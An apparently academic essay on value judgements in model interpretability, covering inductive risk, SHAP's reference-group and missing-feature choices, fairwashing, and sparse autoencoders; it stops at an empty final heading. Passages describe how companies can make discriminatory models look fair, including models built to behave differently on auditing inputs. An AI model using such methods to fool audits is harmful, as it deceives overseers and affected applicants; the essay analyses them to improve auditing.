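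She calls the task of connecting the model to the world the external problem of opacity. It builds on link uncertainty, Sullivan's (2022) term in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is used to explain. Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing segregation. Two kinds of coins lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The coins end up segregated. Anyone can follow this model, but it showed only how segregation could arise. It did not explain segregation in actual cities until many years later, when researchers found evidence, which is still limited, that people's preferences about neighbours influence where they move.

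The internal problem is ensuring that an account of what the model relies on is faithful. Sullivan argues that greater inductive risk raises the standard for solving both problems. For example, researchers studying a high-risk model should use a reliable method of inspection even if it needs much more computing power than a less reliable one.

A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows why solving one problem does not solve the other. As Sullivan recounts, researchers wanted to find patients who could safely recover at home, and a neural network made the most accurate predictions. They had assumed that patients with a low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home. But a more interpretable, rule-based model trained on the same data gave patients with asthma a very low risk of death. The pattern was real in the data, because hospitals sent these patients straight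 to intensive care. A statement that the model lowers the risk score for asthma would have described the model faithfully, but a doctor who took it as a fact about the disease would have sent home the patients who most needed treatment. As far as Sullivan knows, nobody applied explanation methods to the neural network. The researchers inferred that it had probably learned the same pattern, so they did not put the network into use.

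Sullivan also compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The melanoma model has the strongest link to the world, since doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to intervene. Saliency maps, the heatmaps described above, can show which differences in pigment the model relies on, and dermatologists can compare these with what they know. Another network, deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its designers found that it had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. The network seems to respond partly to doctors' decisions to order tests, so its link to the causes of disease is weaker.

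The network with the weakest link is one that Wang and Kosinski built in 2018 to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. The researchers presented this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan points out that people have used claims about reading character from faces to justify racism, sexism and eugenics, and that gay people face discrimination around the world. She concludes that the theory needs more evidence than a harmless one would, and that researchers need a more detailed account of what the network relies on. When Wang and Kosinski looked at saliency maps, they found that the network put a lot of weight on makeup and hairstyle. Prenatal hormones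 do not determine either, so the network's accuracy gave the theory little support.

The comparison does not show that stakes accounted for the difference. Extensive evidence links a mole's appearance to cancer, while the evidence linking facial features to sexual orientation is poor and some of it contradicts the link. If the hormone theory had a probability of 0.3, it would fall below even the 0.5 threshold that applies when both mistakes are equally bad. Sullivan's earlier paper ranked the three networks in the same order, and it left the harm from mistakes for future work. The possible harm was a good reason to look at the saliency maps, but it did not affect what they showed.

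Sullivan's example of racial bias in police stops, where researchers could take a driver's race from the officers' records or from self-reports, also combines two issues. The better label depends partly on the question. Researchers need to know what race officers perceived if they are studying whether officers treat drivers differently because of it, but they need self-reports if they are studying whether people who identify as Black are stopped more often. Someone who defends the separation view can therefore treat the choice of label as part of fixing the question. But whichever label researchers choose, the records will contain mistakes, and deciding how many to tolerate is a matter of inductive risk. Sullivan notes that a false finding of no bias would prevent needed reforms. A false finding of bias would blame officers for something they had not done.

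### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise and argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He agreed that a rational person weighs losses by their probabilities, but he thought this was a way to choose actions. Suppose tests on a sample give a probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, and that this probability is high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Using the strictest standard would still be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both the vet and the doctor the probability and let them decide.

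This example isolates the effect of stakes better than Sullivan's comparison does, since the hypothesis and the evidence are the same in both uses. It also shows how engineers can keep moral judgements out of their reports. An engineer who gives an explanation a probability of 0.8 can add that a reader should rely on it only if relying on a wrong explanation would be less than four times as bad as setting aside a correct one. This threshold follows from the formula, so the engineer does not have to decide how bad either mistake would be.

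Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He wrote that anyone who determines that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted a second hypothesis, that the first has probability *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. That is fair, because people can be 80% confident of something without first accepting a statement about their own confidence. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel likewise uses an idealised scientist who reasons in probabilities to argue that inductive risk does not force even a perfect scientist to make non-epistemic value judgements.

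Real engineers are in a harder position. Jeffrey admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives hypotheses their probabilities, that it would be hard to put into practice even then, and that it did not resemble science as we know it. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability. If an explanation agrees with a model in 94 of 100 tests, the engineer does not yet have a probability that the explanation is faithful. To get one, the engineer has to make assumptions about untested inputs, and has already decided which results to trust. Douglas argues that the public never sees the risks scientists take in such earlier choices, so people who use the results later cannot weigh those risks.

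Some advisers also have to give their results in a particular format. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Suppose a hospital's form allows only "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. An engineer who is 80% sure has to choose between "high" and "medium", knowing that the hospital will treat the two ratings differently.

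Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, takes a position between Jeffrey's and Douglas's. The paper is about binary classifiers, which sort cases into two groups. A bank that trains one to approve loans may set the learning algorithm to treat lending to someone who will not repay as a worse error than refusing someone who would. A bank more willing to take risks would do the opposite. The two banks can use the same training data and still end up with different weights, because each has built its own judgement of which error is worse into its model. Overall accuracy cannot settle which model is better. For example, if 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is right 99% of the time but misses all 10 cases.

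Karaca nevertheless holds that measuring how well a finished model fits its test data is purely epistemic, since it only involves comparing the model's answers with the correct labels. Values affect the choice of test data and the decision about whether the fit is good enough for the intended use. He concludes that social values affect less of science than Douglas suggests. Similarly, when someone inspects a model, counting how often an explanation agrees with it requires no moral judgement, but choosing the test cases and setting the pass mark may require one.

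An inspector can also discover a value judgement in the bank's model. A full explanation of why the bank refused a borderline applicant would include the model's designers' decision to treat bad loans as the worse mistake. An engineer can report this decision without agreeing with it, so the example is compatible with the separation view.

### Believing an explanation and acting on it

In the early 1960s, the philosopher Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner's first premise, that scientists accept hypotheses, but challenged the fourth. He distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. A scientist who only wants to know the truth still has to balance the wish for an answer against the risk of a false one. On this view, *A* and *R* can measure epistemic losses, and the threshold need not depend on anyone's health or freedom.

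The pneumonia model shows why Levi's distinction is appealing. Suppose the researchers thought it 60% likely that the neural network had learned the misleading pattern about asthma. That would have been reason enough not to use the network on patients, since a mistake could have killed someone, but a poor reason to announce as a scientific finding that it had learned the pattern. The researchers could refuse to rely on the network and still treat how it worked as an open question.

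Uygun Tunç and Tunç defend a similar separation between scientific and practical decisions. They accept that scientific knowledge is fallible but deny that this makes its standards arbitrary or calls for social values. Scientists who disagree about evidence can appeal to shared aims such as truth and may agree as more evidence comes in, but people often have no comparable way to settle disagreements about social values. Using these values to set the threshold could therefore make the threshold harder to justify.

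Their argument is convincing for research that can wait. A hospital that has to decide this month whether to use a model cannot wait for researchers to agree, and it may have commissioned the inspection to help it decide. Douglas adds that people treat what scientists affirm as authoritative and act on it, so scientists share responsibility for the mistakes they can foresee. An engineer who tells the hospital that an explanation is "established" knows that doctors will rely on it. The engineer can leave that word out and report only the results.

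Sullivan makes the stronger claim that stakes affect whether someone understands a model's decision at all. She imagines two people, Zoe and Thijs, who get recommendations from a housing website because "users like you" were interested in certain flats. Zoe needs a flat quickly and knows such systems may discriminate by nationality or race, while Thijs has at least six months and no such worry. Sullivan measures understanding by how many questions a person can answer about what would have happened if things had been different. She argues that Zoe must be able to answer more of them than Thijs to count as understanding her recommendations.

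Zoe does have reason to want more information. But if she and Thijs can answer exactly the same questions about the website, it is more natural to say that they understand it equally well, and that this is enough for his purposes but not for hers, than to say that he understands it and she does not. Her hurry also complicates the example, because the risk of discrimination makes it worse for her to trust a bad explanation, which raises her threshold, while the urgency makes it worse to reject a good one, which lowers it.

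The same distinction applies to what a model explains. If a hospital let the melanoma model replace biopsies, the model would still rely on the same patterns of pigment, and those patterns would be no better or worse as signs of cancer. The hospital would only need to be surer about which patterns the model uses and how well they indicate cancer. It should therefore tell its engineers about the planned use before they begin, because they cannot otherwise know how many images to test or which mistakes to look for hardest.

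## Value choices inside feature-attribution methods

Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan, and the applicant asks why. If the model is too complex to read, the bank's engineers will probably use feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. A feature here is one of the model's inputs, such as income, not a pattern of activity inside a network. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, with a proof that only one set of numbers meets certain reasonable requirements. This proof seems to support the view that inspectability can be separated from value judgements, because the engineers' values would not affect an explanation determined by mathematics.

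### How SHAP divides up an output

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. An engineer could calculate the result like this:

1. Choose an order in which to reveal the applicant's features to the model.
2. Record how much the output changes with each new feature.
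3. Do the same for every possible order, and average the changes for each feature.

Each average is a Shapley value. For a feature *i*, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the features in *S*, so the second bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to them. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

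When features interact, the credit each one receives depends on the order in which they are revealed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If an unknown input counts as 0, revealing the first input leaves the output at 0, because 1 × 0 = 0. Revealing the second raises the output to 1, so the second input gets all the credit. Each input comes second in half the orders, so averaging over the orders gives each ½.

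Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the whole difference between the output and the starting value.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always make the same difference get the same contribution.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution to it is the sum of its contributions to those two.

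People often call this division "fair", which here means fair to the features, since the axioms don't cover how applicants are treated. The axioms are also not equally compelling. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than symmetry and dummy, but preferring an axiom because it is convenient is not a moral judgement.

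The more serious gap is in *v*(*S*). A model that takes income and years employed cannot run on income alone, so the engineer has to decide what to put in place of the missing number. The axioms apply to any *v*, so they don't determine which one to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list many versions of the method that give very different results, and conclude that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That goes a little too far, since the proof does rule out other ways of dividing the same payoff, although it doesn't determine which payoff to divide.

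### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

Suppose the bank's model computes

score = 2 × income + years employed

with income in thousands of dollars, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 65. An applicant with an income of 30 and two years in work scores 62, so the bank refuses the loan. To explain this, the engineer fills in unknown features from a reference applicant. The table shows the scores for two possible references, both of whom would get a loan.

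| Features taken from the applicant | Reference: income 40, 5 years | Reference: income 30, 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 68 |
| Income | 65 | 68 |
| Years employed | 82 | 62 |
| Both | 62 | 62 |

With a reference of (40, 5), the applicant's income changes the score by −20 and years employed change it by −3, regardless of the order in which the engineer reveals them. With a reference of (30, 8), the contributions are 0 and −6. The bank could therefore give either low income or a short time in work as the main reason for the refusal, depending on the reference, even though the model, the applicant and the decision are the same.

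In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that an attribution always explains an output in contrast to some reference. On their account, one letter correctly explains why the applicant scored lower than someone who earns more and has worked longer, and the other correctly explains why the applicant scored lower than someone with the same income.

A feature that the applicant shares with the reference always gets an attribution of zero. If a model took points away from women, the bank could compare a refused woman only with successful women, and the explanation would attribute none of the refusal to her sex, although every number in it would be correct. The comparison might have a respectable purpose, such as showing her how women with her income succeed, but the bank would be treating her sex as something that needs no explanation.

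Using everyone in the data as the reference group does not avoid the problem. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model recommends men and rejects women, and 90% of its applicants are men. When an engineer fills in missing features from these applicants, being male adds only 0.10 to a man's score of 1, because the average score is 0.9. If the engineer gives every combination of features equal weight, being male adds 0.50. A company with few female applicants can therefore make its bias look small by explaining only the decisions about men. An auditor who also checked a rejected woman would find that being female contributed −0.9 to her score.

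An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a different calculation. The borrower with 62 points needs three more, from either another $1,500 of income or three more years in work. A contribution of −20 for income might wrongly suggest that only a large rise would help. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values have this problem in general, because an average over many orders does not correspond to any one action.

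### When a feature is missing

The engineer also has to decide whether the known features should affect how the missing ones are filled in. Suppose a model's output is an applicant's postcode, coded as 0 or 1, and postcode perfectly tracks a protected trait such as race, coded the same way. Both features average 0.5, and this applicant has a 1 for both.

Interventional attribution draws missing features from the whole population, while conditional attribution draws them only from people who share the known features. If the engineer knows the applicant's trait but not the postcode, the interventional method uses the population's average postcode value, 0.5. The conditional method uses 1, because everyone with that trait has a postcode value of 1.

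| Known features | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Trait | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the interventional method, the postcode adds 0.5 in either order and the trait adds nothing, so their contributions are 0.5 and 0. With the conditional method, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each feature's average contribution over the two orders is 0.25. The trait's contribution of 0.25 does not break the dummy axiom, even though the model never uses the trait, because knowing the trait changes *v*.

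In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right method depends on the application. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features with both methods. They then set the features to their average values one at a time, in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because changing a feature that the model ignores cannot help an applicant.

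They also took gene data from leukaemia patients and simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped in favour of closely correlated ones. Each test measured success by its users' goal, which was either to get a better score from a particular model or to find the true causes in the data. The results support choosing a method by its purpose, and the researchers did not need a moral judgement in either test to see which method did better.

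### Two ideas of discrimination

The choice is harder when an auditor asks whether the postcode model discriminates, because discrimination can mean different things. American lawyers call it disparate treatment when a lender uses race to decide, and disparate impact when a rule puts a racial group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if the rule never mentions race. Redlining, in which lenders refused loans in neighbourhoods where many Black people lived, shows why someone might look beyond the model's list of inputs.

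Interventional attribution seems to suit the idea of disparate treatment, because it gives no credit to a trait the model does not use. Conditional attribution seems to suit the idea of disparate impact, because it gives some credit to a trait that the postcode stands in for. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar dispute, in which some researchers want a method to detect indirect influence and others find it paradoxical to credit an unused feature. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such credit could lead someone to believe a model is sensitive to a trait when it is not. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but conditional attribution still gave those seven non-zero contributions.

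But an auditor cannot simply match a method to each idea. If the bank replaced its model with one that used race and ignored the postcode, every real applicant would get the same output as before. Conditional attribution would still give 0.25 to each feature, so the auditor could not use it to tell which model uses race. Interventional attribution could distinguish the two models, but only by running them on combinations of race and postcode that no real person has.

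Conditional attribution can also hide direct discrimination. In Merrick and Taly's example, the moving company also records who is good at lifting, and all the good lifters in its data are men. The model uses only sex, but for a man who lifts well, conditional attribution gives 0.05 each to sex and lifting. The company could cite this as evidence that it cares about strength as much as sex.

The size of the conditional contribution also depends on how many features the auditor lists. If the applicant's school also tracked the trait perfectly, postcode, trait and school would each get about 0.17. Kumar and colleagues use a similar case to show that two fairness audits of effectively the same function can give different numbers. They also discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to use only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the trait influences where people live, it would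 come first and get the full 0.5, and the postcode would get 0. The trait's contribution in the same model can therefore be 0, 0.17, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on these choices.

None of these numbers shows whether the disadvantage is justified. The auditor could check whether there is a disadvantage by comparing the average outputs, which are 1 for people with the trait and 0 for everyone else. Chen and colleagues similarly note that checking correlations can reveal proxies without SHAP. Attribution adds a claim about how responsible each feature was, and that claim depends on the choice of *v*.

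Many people make the choice without knowing it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional method, but KernelSHAP, their general-purpose estimator, assumes that features are independent and so in effect uses the interventional one. Researchers still disagree about which to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas Chen and colleagues thought it best to be true to the model in most uses of explainable AI.

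### Age bands and racial categories

Engineers also make choices before they run SHAP, such as whether to group ages into bands or merge racial categories. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of these choices in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. They used ensembles of decision trees and 2018 census data from Virginia, with 46,144 people in a task about income and 25,524 in a task about public health insurance.

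One set of experiments used a newly trained model for each way of grouping the data. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features. Where it had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Some of this movement may reflect real differences between the models, since a model given only age bands cannot use exact ages.

The researchers therefore ran other experiments in which they kept the model fixed and changed only the data they gave SHAP. For one person, dividing age into 12 equal bands reduced age's contribution from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first place to fifth. They also used an algorithm to search for the age bands that would make age look least important. This worked, but it left detectable errors. With two bands in the income data, only 88.6% of explanations added up to the model's actual decision, so an auditor who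 checked the sums would find about one in nine wrong.

Merging racial categories was harder to catch. When the researchers combined White and Black people into one category in the health insurance data, the importance of race fell almost to zero, and 98% of the explanations still matched the model's decisions. An engineer might merge categories innocently, because some contain few people. But an explanation that combines the two groups cannot show an auditor whether Black people do worse than White people. Deciding which groups to keep separate therefore means deciding whose possible disadvantage to look for, although it may look like tidying the data. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover these decisions as well as the finished model.

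### Testing the versions on people

If one version of SHAP helped people make better decisions, that would be a good reason to choose it. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* by comparing eight versions that filled in missing features differently. They used five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews, deciding in each whether the case was a risk. They saw the model's score and usually a chart of the four largest contributions, with short written reasons. The researchers assigned the versions at random, included cases with no explanation and kept the screen otherwise the same.

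No version reliably made people more accurate than having no explanation, but some made them more confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating rose by 58% with conditional attribution, by 55% with a version based on changes that would reverse the decision, and by 49% when average values replaced the missing features. People found the explanations clearest when the researchers sampled each missing feature independently, and least clear when they replaced missing features with zero. The usual automatic quality measures did not predict clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were even associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume short explanations are easier to use.

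The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out modest benefits, and five professionals are too few to show how experts in general would respond. Still, the study gives a bank no evidence that one version leads to better decisions. If the bank chose the version its staff found most convincing, they might become more confident without becoming more accurate. That could suit a company that wants staff to accept the model's advice quickly, but a person wrongly suspected of fraud would be better off with a sceptical reviewer.

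### Disagreement and fairwashing

Krishna and colleagues named one practical effect of these choices the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% said they came across conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means two methods rank the features identically.

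Two attribution methods may disagree because one is a poor approximation, so disagreement alone does not show that values are involved. But better approximations will not remove all disagreement. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method depends on assumptions, citing a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This changes the model and doesn't show which explanation of the original was right, though it may be convenient for engineers. Two methods can also agree because they share a bad assumption.

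A company can exploit the disagreement. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) introduced the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair model look fair through its explanations. Its algorithm, LaundryML, searches for simple lists of rules that closely match a model's decisions but do better on a measure of fairness. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2021) found that such rules could also make decisions about new people and decisions by other models look fair. It proposed calculating the range of fairness scores among rules that closely match the model. If that range is wide, an auditor should not rely on the one list that a company provides.

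The interventional method also has a weakness, because it runs the model on data describing unrealistic people. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP creates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

Someone can show that an explanation is unfaithful without deciding whether discrimination is wrong, so these deceptions do not refute the separation view. In a harder case from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), a bank that favours one demographic group tells a rejected applicant, "If your income were twice as high, you would have received the loan." It could instead have said that belonging to the favoured group would have been enough. Both statements may be true of the model, so the one about income would pass a test of faithfulness,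 but the applicant would not learn about the discrimination.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs can never certify that its reasoning is fair. Their proof sketch uses a model that behaves fairly on every input an auditor tries but unfairly in use. This is a good reason not to let a company predict the auditor's inputs. The problem is smaller for an auditor who can test the model on the actual applications it receives, although even those tests would not distinguish the two postcode models above.

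Popoola and Sheppard also propose that the explanations themselves should not vary with a protected trait among people who are alike in every feature relevant to the task. For example, two equally qualified borrowers might both get loans, but the explanation for one might count debt much more heavily against them. Popoola and Sheppard would call this unfair even though the outcomes are equal. They also require, among other things, that people in different groups should find it about equally hard to act on an explanation and should be equally able to understand it.

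The standard depends on which features count as relevant. If postcode is relevant to the loan, the auditor must compare people with the same postcode and different traits. The earlier example has no such people, so the model passes automatically. If postcode is a proxy for the trait, Popoola and Sheppard's definition excludes it from the relevant features. The auditor then compares people across postcodes, finds that their explanations differ with the trait, and fails the model. Real postcodes correlate imperfectly with race, and a statistic cannot determine how strong the correlation must be before using a postcode counts as unfair.

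### Who picks the question

Someone who holds the separation view can accept all this and reply, as with Sullivan's cases, that each attribution is a correct answer to its own question. Sarpong and Commey say much the same about their multiplication example, where a reference of (1, 0) gives contributions of 0 and 1 instead of ½ each, and both results are valid for their own comparison. The reply works here too, because only calculation remains once somebody has specified the reference group, the treatment of missing features and the categories.

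But the applicant asked only "Why was I refused?" Most applicants have never heard of conditional attribution and could not name a reference group, and a law that requires the bank to give reasons may not specify either. The decision then falls to the bank, which has an interest in the answer, to its engineer, or to whoever wrote the software's default settings, who may not have been thinking of loans.

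Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, say that explanation is not value-neutral because it involves deciding whose understanding matters. They advise engineers to ask who needs an explanation, what that person needs explained and how to deliver it. The separation view already allows values to guide these decisions. SHAP is a stronger objection to that view, because the bank can settle all three questions and still have to choose between a letter about income and a letter about years employed.

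If the engineer reported every explanation, three reference groups, two treatments of missing features and four ways of grouping race would already give 24. An auditor could study them all and see which conclusions hold across them. An applicant with a few weeks to appeal probably could not, so someone would have to select or summarise.

Some settings in a feature-attribution method involve no moral choice. One test is whether evidence or mathematics would settle which setting to use once people had agreed on what they wanted to know. If they would still disagree because they differ over what people owe one another, the choice is moral.

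| Choice | When it is technical | When it is moral |
|---|---|---|
| Units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit | A sound method gives the same result for both | Not in any ordinary case |
| Number of feature orders to sample | More samples bring the estimate closer to the same exact value | When someone must decide how much error an applicant should bear |
| Reference group | The person asking has named the comparison | When it decides which differences between people need a reason |
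| Treatment of missing features | Researchers can test it against their aim, as in the gene study | When it decides whether a proxy counts as using a protected trait |
| Grouping of values | The groups keep every difference the question is about | When it decides whose disadvantage an audit can detect |

The same line of code can therefore involve a moral choice in a loan audit but not in a gene study. This is evidence against the claim that SHAP is value-laden in every use, but it also means that a bank cannot assume a setting is harmless just because biologists treat it as harmless.

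Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. This lets other people object, but a bank could still try many settings and report only the one it liked. A regulator or an ethics board could prevent this by fixing the settings before anyone sees the results. For the loan model, it might require a comparison with all approved applicants, a separate comparison of average outcomes by race, and racial categories that the bank may not merge. The engineers could then calculate the contributions without making further moral choices about these settings. But someone who knows the method, quite possibly one of the same engineers, would first have to explain to the regulator or board what each setting does.

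## Whether a neural network has one correct explanation

An engineer can run SHAP without knowing what happens inside a model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what the parts of a trained network do and how they work together. If every network had one correct division into parts, a good enough method would find it regardless of the inspector's purpose. Inspectors would then have far fewer choices to make than the engineers who set up SHAP.

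### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers called activations. Researchers can record every activation exactly, repeat any run and change any activation during it, which biologists cannot do with a brain. Working out what the activations stand for is harder.

Researchers first studied single neurons, each of which produces one activation, and found some in image models that matched visual concepts people recognise (*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, 2026). But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers began to look for features in patterns across many neurons. They still use "feature" to mean different things, including single neurons, directions in the space of activations and components of circuits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability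 Claims to Generalise* (2026), which lists these meanings, attributes the variation to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

A circuit is a set of parts that together produce a behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that features describe activations in isolation, while a circuit shows how parts in different layers affect one another. For example, a language model will usually complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A circuit for this task might contain some parts that respond to the repetition of "John" and others that copy the remaining name into the answer.

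Researchers test such a proposal by changing the activity of a part of the network. They can set it to zero or to an average value, or replace it with the same part's activity from another run, such as one where Mary gives the drink. If the model then answers "John" to the original sentence, the part influences which name the model chooses.

To find features, researchers often train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the first. For a list of activations *x*, it computes

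*f* = φ(*Wx* + *b*)

and then rebuilds *x* from *f* as accurately as it can. Training sets the weights *W* and *b*, and φ is a simple function that turns many of the results into zeros. The list *f* is much longer than *x*, but only a few of its entries are active for any one text. Many entries turn out to be active only for one recognisable kind of text, and researchers treat these as features. According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), Bricken and colleagues obtained more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, and Templeton and colleagues later extracted about 34 million from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

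### Feature splitting

Neither number measures how many features the network has, because researchers choose the length of *f* before training. When they make it longer, a broad feature often breaks up into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for punctuation might split into separate features for commas, full stops and brackets.

Sometimes the narrow features make no sense to people. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that, on the task with Mary and John, autoencoders split an attribute with only two values into ten or more features. Each feature was active for a small group of examples with no clear meaning in common. Similar features appeared when the random starting point or the training data changed, so chance alone did not explain the result. The paper suggests that the attribute,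 though it seems natural to a person, might not belong in the most compact description of the network.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find a complete list of basic features. When they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some added information that the smaller one had missed, so its list was incomplete. They also trained autoencoders on the features themselves and found that many broke down further, so those features were not basic. They advised researchers to look for basic units by other methods or to choose an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

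Other researchers want to remove the splitting. *C²R* (2026) treats it as a defect of the training objective, which evaluates each example separately, and reduces it by encouraging the autoencoder to use the same features consistently across examples. This is a repair only if the network has a correct set of features; otherwise it reflects a preference for broader features.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a neural network has one correct explanation. They criticise the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", a single natural way to divide a network into parts regardless of what people want to explain. They point out that a biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event within a larger mechanism, or explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither account is more mechanistic. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding something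 often takes several models built for different aims. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

Explanations at different levels can all be correct, as Zednik's different explanations of a loan model can. For example, a text that contains a comma also contains punctuation. Choosing one explanation for its usefulness is therefore compatible with the separation view. Explanations that contradict each other are a bigger problem for that view when nothing in the network shows which is right.

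### How much precision an explanation needs

Every network has at least one exact explanation of each output: the full record of the calculations that produced it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is usually poor because it is neither concise nor illuminating. People want a shorter explanation, so somebody has to decide what to leave out.

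Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a neural network depends on the concepts and assumptions a person starts with, and on what that person wants to do. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by simple addition. As for purpose, crude control of a model requires less detail than a guarantee about its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that explanations are value-laden, and they quote Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that people must also choose how to measure precision.

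Suppose an explanation correctly predicts 99% of a model's outputs, so it gets 10,000 in a million wrong. That may be good enough for a linguist who wants to know how the model handles grammar, but not for someone who has to rule out a rare harmful behaviour. If the model gives dangerous instructions in 100 of the million outputs, all 100 could be among the explanation's errors. Checking 10,000 outputs at random would turn up only about one of those 100.

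The choice of measure can also change which explanation is better. Suppose a second explanation gets 20,000 outputs wrong, twice as many as the first, but predicts all 100 harmful outputs correctly. If an error about a harmful output counts as much as *w* ordinary errors, the first explanation's total is 9,900 + 100*w* and the second's is 20,000, so the second is better whenever *w* is above 101. If the linguist sets *w* at 1 and a safety team sets it at 1,000, they will rightly prefer different explanations of the same model.

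Both explanations are simplifications, and the numbers of errors are facts that the linguist and the safety team can agree on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can therefore also hold that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal structures did not correspond to anything in the world. Likewise, an explanation that predicted the activations at every layer would probably be close to the truth. This is a reason to think networks contain real structure, but it does not show that only one account of that structure could predict the activations so well.

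### Finding explanations in random networks

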